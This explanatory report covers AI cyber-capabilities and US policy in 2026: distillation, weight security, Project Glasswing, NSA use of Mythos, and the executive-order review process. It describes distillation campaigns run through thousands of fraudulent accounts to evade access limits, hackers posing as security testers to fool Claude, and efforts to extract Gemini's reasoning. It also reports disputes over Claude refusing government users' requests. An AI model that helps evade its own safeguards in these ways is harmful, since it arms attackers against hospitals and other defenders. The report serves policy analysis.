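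Z.ai argues that open models help defenders too, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the platform Hugging Face used GLM‑5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests for help. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM‑5.3 once the weights were public.

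The Hugging Face case is a good argument for giving defenders models that won't refuse them, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, and even if it did, a Chinese company could still publish its weights from Beijing.

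### Distilling an American model

In distillation, a developer sends a long list of questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to produce the same answers, by adjusting the student's weights so that each successive word of the teacher's text becomes more probable. A student trained on enough worked solutions to programming problems also gets better at problems that weren't on the list.

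Companies routinely and legitimately train small, cheap versions of their own models on the answers of larger ones. This saves money because the larger model has already been through the expensive trial and error of finding out what a good solution looks like. The larger model can also grade the smaller one's work. A company copying a competitor's model needs a large volume of answers. American developers forbid customers to train competing models this way and watch for unusual use, so the company needs many accounts to collect them.

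Anthropic described three such campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

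Some of the requests Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, because such explanations are better training material than the answer alone. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's responses when Anthropic released a new model, and within a day it redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

Other American developers have made similar complaints. In a memo to a congressional committee the same month, OpenAI wrote that people connected with DeepSeek had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, but didn't blame a government.

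DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusations. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion that it had copied OpenAI's models in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said that it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, but had not added such answers on purpose. That denial covers one earlier model and doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic later described. Anthropic did not publish the records that outsiders would need to check its accusations. It accused companies, and did not show that the Chinese government had ordered or received anything.

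The exchange counts are also weak evidence of what the students learned. 150,000 exchanges is small for frontier training, while 13 million could matter a lot if most of them were long programming sessions. Hacking is a special case because American developers try to block the answers a student would need. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that this may explain Kimi K3's poor exploits, since Moonshot could have copied general programming skill from American models while getting little about hacking.

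The idea fitted the results in July, when Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41. It is harder to apply to GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out soon afterwards and are good at hacking. Perhaps their developers got past the safeguards on American models. They may equally have trained their own models to hack without using American ones, which those safeguards can't prevent. A developer can check automatically whether an exploit runs the attacker's code on the target, so it can let a model try thousands of times and reward each success.

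A restricted release makes distillation harder because the developer knows each of its few dozen partner organisations, and 24,000 false accounts could not go unnoticed among so few. Once the developer sells a version to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 two months after Mythos Preview, it has to rely on safeguards and on spotting false accounts.

### Stealing the weights, or a way in

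Theft would give a rival the American model itself, without any lag. The model's weights are very large files. Developers don't publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. If the developer's network limits outgoing data to a megabyte per second, copying the model would take nearly twelve days, during which an alert security team could notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. The thief would also need enough advanced chips to run the model, but an intelligence service with no customers to serve would need far fewer than Anthropic does.

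A stolen login is easier to get than a copy of the model, but it is less useful because the model stays on the developer's machines, where staff can see what the intruder asks and cut off access.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer's defences should be able to stop.

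| Security level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's rough picture of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
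| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND wrote this before models could do much of a hacker's work. A much smaller team with a good AI agent may now be able to do the work of a hundred people, which would put more attackers at level 4 or 5.

It is hard to know exactly how secure developers are today, partly because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a standard meant to stop most attackers, but it explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an employee. That corresponds roughly to RAND's third level. Anthropic has probably improved its security in the nineteen months since. But three incidents in 2026 involved contractors, business software and an employee, and none would have required a thousand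 people.

Bloomberg reported in April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, in part through one member's job at a contractor and in part by making an educated guess about where to find the model online. The account came from an unnamed person, who said the group wanted to play with new models and not to do damage. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor and said it had seen no sign that the intruders got beyond the vendor's systems. No foreign state has been shown to be involved. Still, the public learned of these users because someone told a journalist, and a spy would have kept the access secret.

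In October researchers at the security startup Cathedral announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its reward program for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. No one has shown that a foreign state took part. Salary records would not give a rival state the model itself, as the weights would, but they would help a foreign intelligence service identify employees who might need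 money.

Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI found no indication that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and the accusation has not yet been tested in court. Here too, there is no public proof that a foreign state was involved.

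### What the government does to protect developers

Three days after the June executive order on frontier models, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security. It makes four officials responsible for helping to protect the technology: the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. They are to consult the president's science adviser and work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that this could include information sharing, joint testing and research with companies, and technical support.

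The NSA is to help through its AI Security Center, which it founded in 2023. The agency can give developers intelligence that they can't buy from a security company. If its analysts intercept a foreign service's plans to break into an AI laboratory, they can warn the laboratory before the attack begins and describe the methods the service has used elsewhere.

Cooperation between developers and agencies also creates a risk of theft. In discussing the executive order, the Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems may come to hold a concentration of sensitive details about models and threats, making them attractive targets. A foreign service that can't break into Anthropic's systems might try an agency that has Anthropic's documents.

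On 8 December the NSA said publicly that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend them (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The statement named no country, company or incident. The NSA is in a good position to know, because it intercepts foreign communications, and it would be surprising if spies ignored companies this important. But it also had a reason to stress the threat that day, because it was responding to reports that its pressure had led developers to pause research on breaking encryption. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

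### How much time does a restricted release buy?

Suppose an American developer gives a new model only to trusted partners, and a rival state will have an equally good model of its own some months later. That delay would be the same if the developer sold the model to everyone, but the restriction keeps the rival from renting the American model in the meantime.

The partners search for flaws such as the missing length check in the invented hospital program. If the program's maker needs one month to publish a patch and the hospitals need another three to install it, the partners have to find a flaw at least four months before the rival gets comparable tools.

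| Rival's lag | Rival catches up | Last day to find a flaw in time | Useful searching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 May | 1 January | None |
| 8 months | 1 September | 1 May | 4 months |
| 12 months | 1 January, a year later | 1 September | 8 months |

Halving the lag from eight months to four leaves the defenders no useful time for searching. Getting hospitals to install patches faster would help just as much as slowing down the rival. If they took one month instead of three, the defenders would have two months to search even with a four-month lag.

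If the lag is short, the patches can also help the rival attack. A partner who finds the flaw on 1 February gets a patch out by 1 March, but the last hospitals don't install it until 1 June. From 1 May the rival can have its new model compare the unpatched and patched versions of the program and write an exploit to use against hospitals that haven't installed the patch, much as GLM‑5.3 did with Firefox.

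UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is in the range of the table where each month makes the most difference. Under these assumptions, it would give the partners zero to three months of useful searching. The assumptions are crude because patching times vary from days at some companies to never at some hospitals, and because a flaw that a partner finds late is still worth repairing, since the rival may not have found it yet.

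Mythos Preview's head start over a rival state depended on what that state could do. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and a state that stole the weights that month would not have had to wait. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that by the end of April, UK AISI had found that GPT‑5.5 could complete a simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI was already selling GPT‑5.5, with safeguards, so a state that could get past those safeguards had to wait only a few weeks. A state that needed open weights had to wait for GLM‑5.3, which was announced a little over four months after Mythos Preview. The wait was less than six months if counted to Anthropic's warning that comparable models had arrived.

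Anthropic says its partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws had a patch by the time GLM‑5.3 came out, or how many organisations had installed the patches.

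## Which agencies get a restricted model, and what do they do with it?

At least three American agencies had access to Claude Mythos Preview by mid-June 2026. The NSA and CAISI had it in April, and CISA got it around 10 June. By most accounts, the agencies tested the model and used it to look for flaws in government code and networks. The Financial Times also reported that the NSA was using it for offensive operations, with help from about six Anthropic engineers. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has confirmed this. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, was arguing in court that using Anthropic's products put national security at risk.

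### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Before announcing the programme on 7 April, the company briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and what one of its officials called "a broader array of actors". The official wouldn't say whether these included the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

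Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. None of the named partners was a government agency, so the public learned about the NSA's access from the press.

Anthropic intended the partners to use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. It expected them to scan source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks carried out with the network owner's permission. Partners sent their requests to Anthropic or to a cloud company that hosted the model, so they didn't need a copy of the weights. Anthropic also expected them to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and it promised a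 public report within 90 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had worked with existing partners and the US government for several weeks beforehand, but it didn't say whether officials could reject a candidate. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. The first group had included few organisations in power, water, health care or communications, and the second filled some of those gaps. The second group also included many vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on.

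Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small company like the hypothetical maker of the hospital program would probably not qualify. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing reached only a tiny share of them.

In August, Anthropic began offering the newer Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders without letting them give the model instructions directly. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers can have the model scan code and list flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask it for an exploit. This is a sensible way to reduce the danger, though a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer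 owns, but anyone can download an open-source program.

### Why CISA had to wait

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed on 19 April that the NSA had access to the model, citing two anonymous sources. One said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, were reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA before the launch, but the agency didn't have the model, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* on CISA later that month.

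The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic doesn't fully explain why the NSA got the model before CISA. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the legal obstacle was. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and MeriTalk reported that a court order from late March left civilian agencies free to work with Anthropic.

CISA had also lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, and President Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A source familiar with Trump's thinking said he associated the agency with a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". It is unclear whether any of this slowed CISA's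 efforts to get Mythos Preview.

Anthropic chose its partners, while the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury negotiated for civilian agencies. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed government use of the model with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House budget office told agencies to prepare for access, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Slop News. By 29 April the White House was also drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, according to sources in another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

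Officials later discussed having CISA coordinate scans of all federal agencies' networks, according to three anonymous sources in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access around 10 June but still had no clear guidance from the White House. None of these reports identifies an official who could have given CISA the model in April, and perhaps nobody was sure who had that authority.

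CISA waited about nine weeks for Mythos Preview, roughly half the time between that model's announcement and the announcement of GLM‑5.3, the Chinese model that can build complete exploits. By the time CISA got access, Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview's successor to existing partners.

The harm this did is harder to estimate. Software makers in Project Glasswing could search their own products and send patches to everyone, including CISA. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking, also came out in late April. The delay probably mattered most for software the government wrote itself, since Apple and Microsoft had no reason to search that. It may also have left power companies and banks with less help, because they often ask CISA which threats to deal with first.

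### Searching code and testing networks

By July, CISA was using the model on government code, according to anonymous sources cited in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also carries out practice break-ins for other agencies, did the work. CPO Magazine, citing similar sources, reported that the team had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. That finding is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the flaws were or how many were fixed.

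The NSA has red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd.

An anonymous US official gave a milder account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing and that it had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them as quickly. A US official also told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos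 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

The milder account is probably closer to the truth, because Warner was repeating a conversation and finding a flaw is easier than breaking in. But officials have a reason to play down flaws in classified systems, and the two anonymous officials may be the same person. It would also help to know where the model started, because the result would be less alarming if the red team gave it a login inside the network than if it broke in from the public internet.

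According to Defense One's sources, some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos 5 because new export restrictions, meant to protect national security, had forced Anthropic to withdraw it. The agency's red teams, which test the security of classified networks, reportedly lost the model because their access came through Project Glasswing. Other parts of the agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

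### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The dispute was over these two uses and did not include hacking foreign governments.

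In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. Trump had also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

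The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider government ban. On 8 April, the day after Mythos Preview was announced, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's other measure. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). For the time being, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not get new Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors could use Claude only in work that wasn't for the Pentagon.

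The 2018 law at issue before the D.C. Circuit defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to spy on, disrupt or block its use. That definition clearly covers a foreign spy who hides a backdoor in a router, but much less obviously covers an American company that openly refuses to let its product do certain things.

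The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work as needed. It rejected Anthropic's claim that it was being punished for its political views, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

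The Pentagon's concern about reliability is reasonable, because an officer who plans an operation around Claude needs to know what it will refuse to do. But the law also requires the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the Pentagon had an obvious alternative, which was to stop buying from a company it didn't trust. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the government had needed to act quickly and that Anthropic might add "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

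On 27 August, Judge Lin had ruled for Anthropic on the other designation, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

The NSA's use of Mythos Preview supports her point about sabotage. It is weaker evidence against the reliability argument, because an agency can find a tool useful for finding flaws and still not want to depend on it in a war. But it makes the urgency hard to believe, because part of the same department was starting to use a new Anthropic model in April, while the removal order was in force.

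The technology industry association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse notes that it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, which is suggestive but a small sample.

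### Anthropic engineers inside the NSA

In early June the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Other outlets repeated the story but added no further confirmation. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) describes the engineers as reportedly teaching NSA staff to use the model and building custom applications. The reports don't establish whether the NSA has used the model to attack a real target or only to prepare.

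The NSA may have turned to Anthropic for practical reasons. The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could also run on older chips. Mythos was therefore supposedly the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Wiles personally approved the arrangement. The White House also approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress's agreement.

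The contract was not final when that report came out, but the draft reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use". If so, the White House was ready to accept terms close to those that had led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic, and it wanted them to be a template for other companies.

The argument for offensive use is that rivals will use AI in attacks regardless of what the NSA does, and that spying on foreign governments is part of the agency's job. Having a supplier's staff on site is also normal. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that contractors with security clearances had always worked alongside the government's hackers, and that only the tool had changed.

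Krell is right about the staffing, but the switch to a model matters too. A contractor who writes one exploit can explain it to a colleague, who can check that it won't spread beyond its target. A model may take hundreds of steps in an hour, and reviewing them all would use up much of the time it saves. Anthropic's engineers might make such work safer, since they know how the model tends to fail.

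Offensive use is also in tension with Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the programme would use these abilities "for defensive purposes", and it asks companies around the world to run the model on their own code. If the same model helps the NSA break into foreign networks, some of those companies may wonder whether the agency will learn about their flaws before they can fix them. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic would be helping one group of customers fix the kind of flaws that another customer wants to exploit, and an American company can't easily reassure a foreign hospital or power company about secret work for the NSA.

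Little is publicly known about who supervises this work. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) lists who approves targets and how classified use is overseen among the unresolved questions. Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA, largely in secret, and Rudd had evidently discussed the network tests with Warner. But if the anonymous officials are right, a senior member of the Senate committee still had a badly mistaken idea of the results. That is a discouraging sign for the oversight of attacks, which are harder to explain and even more secret than the tests.

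The reported ban on processing Americans' data would be another check only if someone enforced it. Stolen foreign emails can include messages to and from Americans, and the agency may not know this until the model has read them. On a classified network, Anthropic probably can't monitor use as it does with ordinary customers.

### OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders

OpenAI lets many more people apply. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it contrasted its approach with restricting advanced hacking abilities to "a very small group of approved partners". Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI checks applicants' identities and relaxes the model's safeguards for those it approves. In May it also began a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure.

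OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with requests about a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

| Level | Intended work | Response in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5 with standard safeguards | General work and programming | Refused to write an exploit and offered to help find affected machines |
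| GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access | Reviewing code, studying malicious software, checking patches | Wrote an exploit and a practice server to try it on, but wouldn't attack a live address |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | Authorised penetration tests and red-team exercises | Prepared an attack on the live address and broke into a test machine |

GPT‑5.5‑Cyber differs from GPT‑5.5 mainly in that it refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable. Approved users still can't get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use logins that resist phishing, where a hacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing.

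OpenAI also previewed the model for the White House, CAISI and some congressional committees, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. An anonymous source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). UK AISI's April tests of ordinary GPT‑5.5 make that plausible.

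Open applications can reach a small hospital supplier that Project Glasswing would probably leave out, but state-backed hackers can apply too. The GTG‑1002 group posed as security testers to fool Claude, and Binance says the hackers who robbed it in October 2026 tricked one of its engineers with a job interview at an invented company. Checking an applicant's passport also doesn't prove that the applicant has permission to attack a particular network. OpenAI says it uses stronger verification and monitoring for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which should catch some impostors.

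The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners in June. On 6 October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that apply and qualify, and moved Project Glasswing's members into the level called Specialized Access. The available models include Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model that CISA had waited nine weeks for.

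## How does the United States review models before release?

Since Anthropic picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the federal government has set up a process to examine such models before release and help pick their users. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can let the government try an unreleased model for up to 30 days if the model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has refused to publish the detailed rules. By early October officials had used the process on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to anonymous sources in Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). In December VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but did not name them.

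### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The unit became CAISI in 2025, and the department extended the arrangement in May 2026. The agreements gave government testers access to new models but did not provide for informing the public about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM‑5.2 and Kimi K3, which it could test without an American company's permission. Outsiders know much less about its tests of unreleased American models.

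Having an agreement probably helped CAISI in April, when it was testing Mythos Preview while CISA had to wait. But the agreements gave the government no say in who else could use a model, which had become an important decision with Mythos Preview.

By early May the White House was considering an executive order on government access to new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump was due to sign one on 21 May with technology executives present. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the plan collapsed hours beforehand because a top adviser and some of the executives objected, and that Trump hadn't really wanted to regulate AI. On 2 June he signed an order with a 30-day review window, which was shorter than the one in the abandoned draft.

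### What Section 3 of the order says

Section 3, which takes up less than two pages of the text filed with the Federal Register, established the review process. It put the Treasury secretary, the NSA's director and CISA's director in charge, and gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to design a test and a framework for using it. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, the institute that CAISI belongs to. CAISI had tested unreleased models since 2024, but on paper it would only give advice.

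Clause (a) directs the agencies to build a classified benchmark for measuring a model's hacking ability and to choose a threshold. In a hypothetical benchmark of 50 unpublished software flaws, the threshold might be working exploits for 20 of them. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't be covered unless it also reached the hacking threshold. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

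The same clause leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to the choice of threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and the law firm Ropes & Gray both read it as also giving the NSA's director the final decision on each model.

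Under the framework, clause (b) lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered, even while it is still under development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", which seems to count the government as a trusted partner too. Fortune (2026) described this as a review of up to 30 days before launch. But a public launch may come weeks after the partners get the model, so the government may see it earlier than that description suggests.

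The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The requirements on use matter a lot with the NSA, because the order doesn't rule out the agency spending the 30 days looking for exploits for its own hackers instead of measuring what a model can do.

The last part of clause (b) lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get covered models. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements over the choice.

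Clause (c) rules out a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but it applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### A hypothetical model on a calendar

The table uses an invented example, with invented dates, in which a developer called Larkspur is about to finish a model called Heron. It combines the text of the order, what anonymous sources have told reporters, and the government's description of documents it has refused to release.

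| Date | What happens | Basis for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkspur sees Heron write working exploits and asks the government whether the model is covered | Executive order |
| 8 March | The NSA's director decides that Heron passes the threshold | Executive order, as commonly read |
| 10 March | The government's 30 days begin. Heron sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, and Larkspur restricts its own employees' use | Executive order for the 30 days, anonymous sources for the security rules |
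| 20 March | Larkspur sends the National Cyber Director's office a confidential list of customers | Government's description of withheld documents |
| 2 April | Larkspur receives an email with the names of the partners cleared for early access | Government's description of withheld documents |
| 9 April | The 30 days end and the partners get Heron | Executive order |
| 7 May | Larkspur sells Heron to the public | Larkspur's choice, since the order sets no date |

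The order sets no time limit for the first step. If the NSA took a month to decide whether Heron was covered, every later date would slip by about three weeks. The order also doesn't specify what happens if a reviewer finds something alarming on 25 March. Larkspur could add safeguards or postpone the release, but nothing in Section 3 would stop the company from going ahead anyway.

The review also takes time that the partners need. Under the earlier assumptions about rivals and patching, partners have at most three months of useful searching, and Heron's partners lose one of those months to the review. Agencies can make up for some of this loss by searching the government's own code during the review, but they can't do much for a bank whose software they have never seen.

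Denying most of Larkspur's employees access to Heron would make theft harder. It could also slow down the people responsible for fixing what the reviewers find, unless the rules exempt them.

### A finished framework that nobody could read

On 3 August an administration official announced that the framework was finished, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The next day officials previewed the framework for a handful of technology companies and told them it would stay private. The officials also planned a public event to promote it later that month, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

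Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft of the rules and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. Consulting them made sense because developers know things about their models that officials don't, but it also meant that three companies had helped write rules their smaller competitors couldn't read.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios, whose sources had attended or heard about the White House meetings. They said that a covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". That sounds vaguer than the order's classified threshold, though the framework may leave the precise test to the classified benchmark. The security rules in the Heron example come from the same reporting, which Protect Democracy's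 *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal offices on 1 September to get the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. It narrowed its request after an agreement in mid-September. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

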